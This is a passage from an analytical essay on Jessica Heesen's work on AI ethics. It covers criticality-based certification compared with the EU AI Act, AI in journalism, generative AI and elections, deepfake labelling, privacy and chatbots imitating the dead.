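They also explained why the result could not be a number. In a hazard analysis, engineers trace how a part's failure could lead to an accident and, if they know the failure rates, calculate how likely that is. Werner Damm, a safety researcher in Oldenburg, said in one of the paper's interviews that engineers could trace such chains for learning systems too, but had no reliable way to determine how often these systems misclassify something. Harm to social norms is even harder to quantify. The paper therefore treated criticality as a precaution under uncertainty and conceded that fixed levels were hardly possible yet.

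The sharpest criticism comes from one of the co-authors, the ethicist Peter Dabrock. He argues that if criticality depends on both what a system learns and where people use it, regulators must either follow every change with a very dense set of rules, which would obstruct innovation, or rely on liability and consumer protection after the event. In the second case, he doubts that criticality adds much beyond a first check of technical robustness. A certificate based on criticality might even give a false impression of safety, to the detriment of the people whose data the system uses.

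The paper argues for checking AI systems in advance because people harmed by AI often lack the knowledge and resources to defend themselves afterwards. This is a good reason to keep such checks, but it does not show that they can track a changing system. The paper accepts part of Dabrock's point by calling criticality necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI and by demanding quick and simple complaint procedures. Companies can divide responsibility among themselves by contract, except in critical areas, but they should not be able to pass all of it to consumers. Public authorities bear full responsibility. A smart refrigerator, for instance, should reorder food only if its owner has expressly allowed it, ideally within limits on quantity or price.

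In her interview, Heesen says an assessment of criticality has to state its norms openly and discuss conflicts between values. She asks which risks are acceptable for whom, and whether the benefit of an application can offset possible harm. Whoever assigns a grade has already taken a position on these questions, so the grade cannot be used to settle them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Like the Plattform papers, the Act grades the risk of most systems by their use, so the two can differ only in which risk level they assign to a use and who checks it.

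| Use | White paper of 2020 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No certificate needed | No special duties |
| Allocating university places | Certification by an accredited third party | High-risk; the maker assesses its own system |
| Credit scoring | State certification if the provider has great market power | High-risk whatever the provider's size; the maker assesses its own system |
| Self-driving cars | Official approval | Left to the law on vehicle approval, which is to take up the Act's requirements |
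| Remote biometric identification | Restrictions or a ban possible | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions; other uses mostly high-risk |

The Act kept the list that Heesen and colleagues had criticised. The Commission considers criteria such as dependence and reversibility when it changes the list, but makers do not have to apply them to each product. A maker can still argue that its system poses no significant risk despite falling into a listed area, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This brings back some of the individual assessment that the 2021 paper called for, but leaves it to the maker, which has the strongest interest in a low rating.

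Lists have the advantage that a company can look up its duties, although even this is harder than it sounds. The *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) classified the AI products and projects in the Plattform's own inventory for Germany under the 2021 draft, with the help of computer scientists and lawyers, and concluded that the draft needed more concrete wording. Weighing harm and room to act without a list would hardly have given companies more certainty.

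The list of high-risk uses does not cover the newspaper's ranking, since the ranking does not aim to influence how people vote. Under the 2021 criteria, by contrast, an assessor could consider the harm to local democracy and would rate the system as more critical if the town had no other paper.

The larger difference is that the white paper called for an outside examiner for the university places, while the Act relies on the maker's own documentation, backed by supervision from the authorities. The Act is also more lenient towards systems that keep learning. Heesen and colleagues wanted regular inspections of them, but the Act requires no new assessment for changes that the maker planned and documented at the outset.

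Neither scheme was originally designed for general-purpose models. A large language model can draft a letter, sort job applications or advise a patient, so its maker cannot determine its criticality from a single context of use. A rule in the 2021 paper helps, because it treats any combination of AI systems as a new system that needs its own assessment. By extension, a company that builds recruitment software on a language model would have that software assessed. But many companies would then be testing the same model, most of them without access to its training data, and all their products would inherit its faults.

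The Act therefore adds separate duties for the makers of such models, in force since August 2025. Makers have to document the model and summarise its training data. Stricter rules apply if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold does not depend on how the model is used, so the Act departs here from the principle it shares with Heesen. Some of her group's criteria would still work for the model itself, namely the number of users, links to other systems and the lack of alternatives.

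### Delays and missing standards

The duties for listed high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27 of that year and postponed them to December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is August 2, 2028. In 2020 the white paper demanded an outside examiner for the program that allocates university places. The Act's high-risk duties will apply to that program from December 2027, but they do not make an outside examiner compulsory.

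The Commission proposed the delay on the grounds that technical standards were not ready. Heesen and colleagues had described the same gap in November 2020, when hardly any AI standard was concrete enough to certify against. Examiners also lacked tools and expertise. The white paper suggested building on existing bodies, with the TÜV testing companies responsible for functional safety and the Federal Office for Information Security for IT security.

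Germany has since gained several resources for certifying AI. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2021) is a test catalogue connected with the project Zertifizierte KI ("Certified AI"), which develops criteria, methods and tools for examiners. Wrobel's institute therefore had a stake in the certification he recommended, though it also had the practical experience that the white paper found lacking elsewhere. VDE's specification followed in 2022. Since December 2023, companies have also been able to seek certification under an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI and is process certification in the white paper's terms. A university that buys admissions software from a certified company learns that the company has orderly procedures, but still has to find out whether the software treats applicants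 fairly.

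## Disinformation, journalism and privacy, 2021 to 2026

*Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus* ("AI in journalism", 2023), a white paper Heesen wrote with five co-authors for the Plattform, applies the idea of certifying AI to journalism. It recommends that media companies use only AI systems that meet set standards of security and quality, because the media count as critical infrastructure. Heesen's co-authors were a political scientist, a lawyer, two journalism scholars and a trade unionist. The group drew on a July 2022 workshop with journalists and published the paper a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

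### AI in the newsroom

The white paper follows a news story from research through production to distribution. In research, AI helps with material that nobody could read in full, such as the 11.5 million documents in the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies. The news site BuzzFeed trained an algorithm on flight patterns typical of FBI and Homeland Security aircraft, applied it to public flight data and found surveillance planes registered to front companies. In production, newsrooms already used software to write up weather, traffic, sport and share prices. Bloomberg News said such content made up a third of its output.

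In distribution, some daily papers used a system that predicts an article's reach, and so its advertising income, and then recommends whether to charge for it. At the regional newspaper, such a system could put the report on the swimming pool behind a paywall without anyone asking whether residents needed to read it.

Under German press law, journalists have a duty of care for the content, origin and truth of what they publish. If an AI system leads them to spread a false report, the editors, not the developers, are liable. Heesen and colleagues therefore call a final human check indispensable. But they also describe automated weather reports and constituency election results that no editor sees before publication. In those cases, they say, humans contribute by choosing the training data, deciding where to use the system and setting quality criteria. The two positions are compatible only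 if routine reports are an exception to the final check. Heesen and colleagues don't specify in the white paper which reports would qualify, although routine reports such as election results can also be wrong.

They also want newsrooms to be able to explain afterwards how an AI-generated text arose from the model's training data. A newspaper that rents a large language model cannot do this. It can at most record the instructions it gave, the sources it supplied and the changes an editor made.

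The risks to variety of opinion are mostly economic. Small newsrooms can rarely build their own AI systems, and buying them makes the newsrooms dependent on large American or Chinese companies. A language model trained on good journalism would be valuable enough to give its owner a monopoly. Heesen and colleagues suggest public funding for shared models, possibly through a digital version of the German broadcasting fee. Variety can also suffer inside a newsroom, because AI only finds what already exists in machine-readable form, which can include council minutes but not conversations among regulars at the pool.

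They are more careful about filter bubbles, the idea that personalised news leaves people with only the views they already hold. They concede that researchers have had difficulty showing that these bubbles exist, but advise newsrooms to personalise only some segments of their service. The advice makes sense even if filter bubbles are rare, because a public sphere in Heesen's sense needs some stories that everyone can come across.

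AI might also help editors find their own biases, for instance by counting how often they quote women as technical experts. The newsroom first has to decide what share it wants, in which articles and over what period. The VCIO tables require the same kind of normative decisions.

The recommendations are addressed to nearly everyone involved. Among other things, the white paper asks for:

- labels on all media products made with AI and on AI moderation of comments, and preferably a mention of AI used in background research;
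- an updated press code, press law and copyright law;
- access for journalists to platform data, which EU law had reserved for approved researchers;
- AI expertise on the boards that supervise public broadcasters;
- financial help for small newsrooms and freelancers, or cooperation with larger media companies.

### Elections and generative AI

In 2021, Heesen was lead author of a Plattform Lernende Systeme paper on AI and voting decisions. She returned to the subject in May 2024, two weeks before the European election, in an interview published by the platform, *Demokratische Wahlen im KI-Zeitalter* ("Democratic elections in the age of AI").

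Heesen argues that disinformation is old but generative AI makes it more dangerous. People can now fake a politician's statements, as they did when they used an imitation of Joe Biden's voice in phone calls advising American voters how to vote. They can also use fake nude pictures to blackmail women in politics. More broadly, she worries that people may come to distrust genuine reports. Once everyone knows that recordings can be fake, a populist can dismiss a real one as a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

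She also warned that chatbots often gave wrong answers about parties and politicians, and said people must not mistake them for search engines. *KI im Superwahljahr 2024* ("AI in the super election year 2024"; Bieber, Heesen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. In April 2024, someone living in Germany and born on 8 May 2008 asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) whether they could vote in the European election on 9 June 2024. It gave the minimum age as 18. Germany had lowered it to 16 for this election, so a German citizen with that birthday could vote. The example comes from an old model and is weak evidence of how often current ones are wrong. Chatbots and search engines are also less distinct now that search engines display AI summaries, which Heesen discusses in a later interview.

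When asked what would keep elections fair, Heesen named good journalism, independent and varied media, media education, and citizens who check content before they share it. She made no specific demands of platforms, the state or schools, but the white paper she published that July with Christoph Bieber, Armin Grunwald and Frauke Rostalski contains such demands.

| Addressee | What the white paper asks |
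|---|---|
| Platforms | Block accounts that spread political falsehoods on a significant scale, or limit their reach |
| The state | Enforce EU rules that make large platforms disclose who pays for advertisements and whom they target |
| Schools and adult education | Teach people to deal with AI and to judge sources |
| Journalists | Learn to use generative AI and to check material that may come from it |
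| Citizens | Compare what they see with other trustworthy sources |

The white paper adds that society must not shift responsibility for fair elections onto citizens, which corrects the interview's emphasis. It also warns against the opposite mistake, digital paternalism that underestimates voters.

The demand on platforms is the most far-reaching and the least developed. Bieber and colleagues want platforms to act against accounts because corrections to single posts come too late. They offer Germany's Network Enforcement Act as a model, but that law made platforms remove illegal posts, and many political falsehoods are legal. Someone would have to decide what counts as false and how much falsehood justifies acting against an account. The white paper acknowledges the danger of censorship and calls for safeguards under the rule of law, but it doesn't say who should make these decisions.

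### What happened in 2024 and 2025

It is easier to show that people used AI in a campaign than that it changed any votes. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, someone posted a fake recording on Facebook in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes. Both denied it at once, but the country's rules on statements just before an election made it hard to spread the correction. These conditions strongly favoured the forger, but it is still unclear how many people changed their vote because of the recording.

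In spring 2024 Bieber and colleagues found too little data to judge reliably how generative AI was affecting elections. They doubted that it was deciding them and expected indirect effects, above all a loss of trust. They also suspected that the way social media spread falsehoods was a bigger problem than the share of them made with AI.

In *KI und Wahlen* ("AI and elections"), a Konrad Adenauer Foundation publication, Muñoz and Laumann describe 2024 as the year in which AI first played a significant role in German campaigning. They see both opportunities for citizens' participation and risks of manipulation. According to XplaiNLP's *Interview with DW*, before the 2025 federal election the broadcaster Deutsche Welle investigated AI-generated influencers who looked like attractive women and spread right-wing disinformation. Such a fact check can establish that these accounts exist, but not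 that they persuaded anyone.

The evidence therefore supports Heesen's claim that AI gives manipulators new tools, but it doesn't show that these tools changed the result of the European or German election. Bieber and colleagues argue that democracies should act regardless, because an attempt to deceive voters violates democratic standards even if it fails. That is a good reason for rules against deception, but how much freedom of speech to give up for them still depends on how large its effect is.

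### Labelling duties

The transparency duties of the EU AI Act have applied since August 2026, too late for both elections. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for clearly artistic or satirical work. Makers of generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, with a short transition period for products already on the market.

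The rules are more lenient for text. Publishers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone bears editorial responsibility. An automated constituency result therefore needs a label if nobody checks it, but an AI-written report on a council meeting doesn't once an editor has approved it. Both would need labels under the recommendations in the 2023 white paper.

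The exemption is partly in line with the white paper's position that editors are responsible for what they publish. It also spares newsrooms a label that may put readers off an accurate article. Only about 20 per cent of people in Germany favour the use of AI in journalism, according to Medienanstalt NRW (2024), the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia. But readers who object to AI-written news can no longer tell which articles to avoid, and a hurried editor may approve an article without reviewing it properly.

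Labels are least effective against people who intend to deceive. Bieber and colleagues make this point about cryptographic proofs of origin, which are digital signatures that show where a file comes from. Hostile actors will not use them, so the signatures can confirm that a recording is genuine but will rarely expose a fake. They are still useful against the liar's dividend, because a broadcaster could use them to prove that an embarrassing recording is real.

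### The transatlantic position paper

In March 2025, researchers from Tübingen and the University of North Carolina met in Chapel Hill to discuss how democracies should govern AI. The meeting led to a short position paper by Clark, Baur and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance & Democracy*. Heesen is one of its 20 signatories, eight of whom are from Tübingen, but the paper doesn't attribute any passage to her. The University of Tübingen's *Transatlantic Scholars Unite on AI Governance Principles* (2025) names her as the contact person.

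It responds to the loss of the Trade and Technology Council, where the EU and the United States had coordinated their AI policies. The council stopped meeting after Donald Trump's election in 2024, and the signatories wanted researchers to continue the conversation. They assume that AI is not inevitable and that democracies can decide how it develops.

Their principles fall under six headings: democratic values and social cohesion, accountability and open standards, human-centred research, human rights, stable work, and environmental responsibility. The more specific principles include putting collective benefit above efficiency and acting against dependence on a few AI providers. The paper then sets research goals in five areas.

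| Area | One of the research goals |
|---|---|
| Democratic resilience and oversight | Measure how AI surveillance at work affects democratic participation |
| Law and regulation | Find out how antitrust law can prevent concentration in AI markets |
| Social and economic effects | Study how to share productivity gains fairly |
| Extremism and communities | Test forms of public engagement such as citizens' councils |
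| Infrastructure and environment | Find measures for the full environmental impact of large AI systems |

Clark and colleagues do not rank the principles, so the paper gives no guidance when, say, open standards conflict with the protection of vulnerable groups. They acknowledge that turning general principles into concrete terms is the hard part, and cite the AI Ethics Impact Group's 2020 report, which had tried to do that. Some of the research goals also presuppose an answer. One is to study which media narratives effectively challenge "techno-solutionist" approaches, which assume that technology can fix social problems, but not when such approaches might be right. The goal on workplace surveillance is more promising, because researchers could measure the effect and might find none.

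### Privacy and democracy

That goal rests on an older German idea. In 1983 the Constitutional Court stopped parts of a planned census and derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitution. This right lets people decide, in principle, how their personal data are used. The court reasoned that people who cannot tell who knows what about them may change their behaviour to avoid attention, for example by staying away from a meeting if they expect the authorities to record who attends. This harms both the person and the common good, because a democracy depends on citizens who are able to act and take part.

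Heesen worked on privacy from 2013 to 2021 in Forum Privatheit, a German research network, and then in its successors. In her 2021 handbook chapter on information ethics, she cites the judgment alongside Jürgen Habermas's history of the public sphere. The court's reasoning suits her approach, which started from freedom of action. If surveillance makes people give up things they would otherwise have done, it damages the public sphere even when nobody misuses the data.

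Her later work links privacy to democracy in two further ways, through the press and through political advertising. The journalism white paper calls for AI systems used by investigative reporters to be secure against surveillance, since a source who fears exposure will not talk. In political advertising, a party with enough personal data can show each voter a different message, a practice called microtargeting. Bieber and colleagues object that election advertising belongs in public, where opponents can contradict it. Even if a voter likes the advertisement and has agreed to the use of her data, the public loses the chance to hear and answer the claim.

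Age checks in virtual worlds bring two of Heesen's commitments into conflict. The 2025 position paper aims to protect children, while the *Ethik-Briefing* of 2020 includes anonymity in public among its principles. An operator that asks every visitor for an identity card to protect children also records who the adults are. Confirming only that a visitor is over 16, without passing on a name or date of birth, would disclose less personal data. Digital credentials that people hold themselves can do this, though someone still has to issue them, and people without the required documents may be shut out.

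### Digital copies of the dead

From July 2022 to February 2024, the Edilife project studied chatbots and avatars that imitate people who have died. A team from Tübingen and the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology published the results in *Ethik, Recht und Sicherheit des digitalen Weiterlebens* ("Ethics, law and security of digital afterlife") (Ammicht Quinn, Heesen and colleagues, 2024). One of their examples is Eugenia Kuyda, a Russian programmer who trained a chatbot on thousands of text messages from a dead friend. Her idea led to the companion service Replika.

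Such a copy creates problems that the dead person can no longer settle. A woman might state in her will that her avatar should be deleted after a year, while her son wants to keep talking to it and her daughter fears that its remarks will replace her own memories of her mother. The avatar may also change after the woman's death in ways she would have rejected. Ammicht Quinn and colleagues ask whether existing legal protection of a dead person's personality is enough, or whether new laws and technical safeguards are needed.

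The team also considers public memory, which is the subject of a paper by its four Tübingen members, Meitzler, Heesen and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Afterlife and the Future of Collective Memory*. Some museums let visitors question digital representations of Holocaust survivors. The software picks out keywords in the question and plays a suitable clip from long recorded interviews. It may choose the wrong clip, but the survivor really spoke every sentence in it. A generative model trained on the same interviews could answer far more questions, including some the survivor never considered, but visitors could not tell testimony from invention. A family can perhaps accept this risk for itself, but the public also has a stake in how a historical witness is represented, and the consent of the survivor or the heirs does not remove that stake.

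### Consent and very large data sets

The strongest objection to this approach is that its main tools, consent and data minimisation, fit poorly with how developers build large models. To consent, people need to know who will use their data and for what, but developers collect text from millions of people for purposes nobody has yet thought of, and can't easily remove one person's contribution afterwards. Data minimisation means collecting no more than a purpose requires, but a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose and usually improves with more data.

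Avatars of the dead have the same problem on a small scale. The imitation improves as the developer uses more messages, but conversations also include messages from other people. Kuyda's friend could at most have consented to the use of his own. The Edilife study therefore examines the data of the person represented separately from the data of other people involved in the training and of those who talk to the avatar.

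The journalism white paper partly addresses this. It proposes special training data for newsrooms, certified against relevant criteria, and calls for developers to disclose what went into a system. This could work for a narrow tool. But newsrooms that want fluent text will probably build on a general model, and certifying the added data would not help the people whose posts the model's developer has already collected.

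The 1983 judgment itself may offer a better reply, because it did not require consent in every case. It allowed the state to restrict the right in the public interest if a clear law set the purpose and safeguards. The 2025 position paper suggests a similar approach by listing "collective self-determination" alongside individual protections. On this view, a society could decide collectively which data developers may use and on what terms, even where asking each person is impossible. The paper doesn't explain how such decisions would work or what would happen to people who disagree with the majority.

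### Chatbots and human control

In the later Plattform interview, where she compares AI infrastructure to a privately owned road network, Heesen repeats the *Ethik-Briefing*'s call for humans to keep the final say. She adds that people often leave decisions entirely to the system because they lack time or skill, or trust it too much. This concern is more practical than whether a human formally has the last word, since an overworked official can approve every recommendation without reading it.

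She also describes slower damage from AI-generated content. "AI slop", cheaply made AI videos meant to attract quick clicks, degrades public communication and draws attention away from relevant content, even if it deceives nobody. She adds that information becomes harder to verify when AI systems learn from AI-generated material. Her example is the false pictures of peacock chicks that appeared in established search engines in 2023. She argues that users should control the AI used for public communication, and that it should give priority to content that serves the common good. Her 2013 demand that such steering be justified applies here too.

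These remarks are about systems that advise people or produce content, not AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The principles and research goals in the 2025 position paper mention surveillance, extremism and concentrated power, but not loss of human control over AI or a catastrophe caused by AI. This omission is not evidence of what Heesen thinks about either risk.
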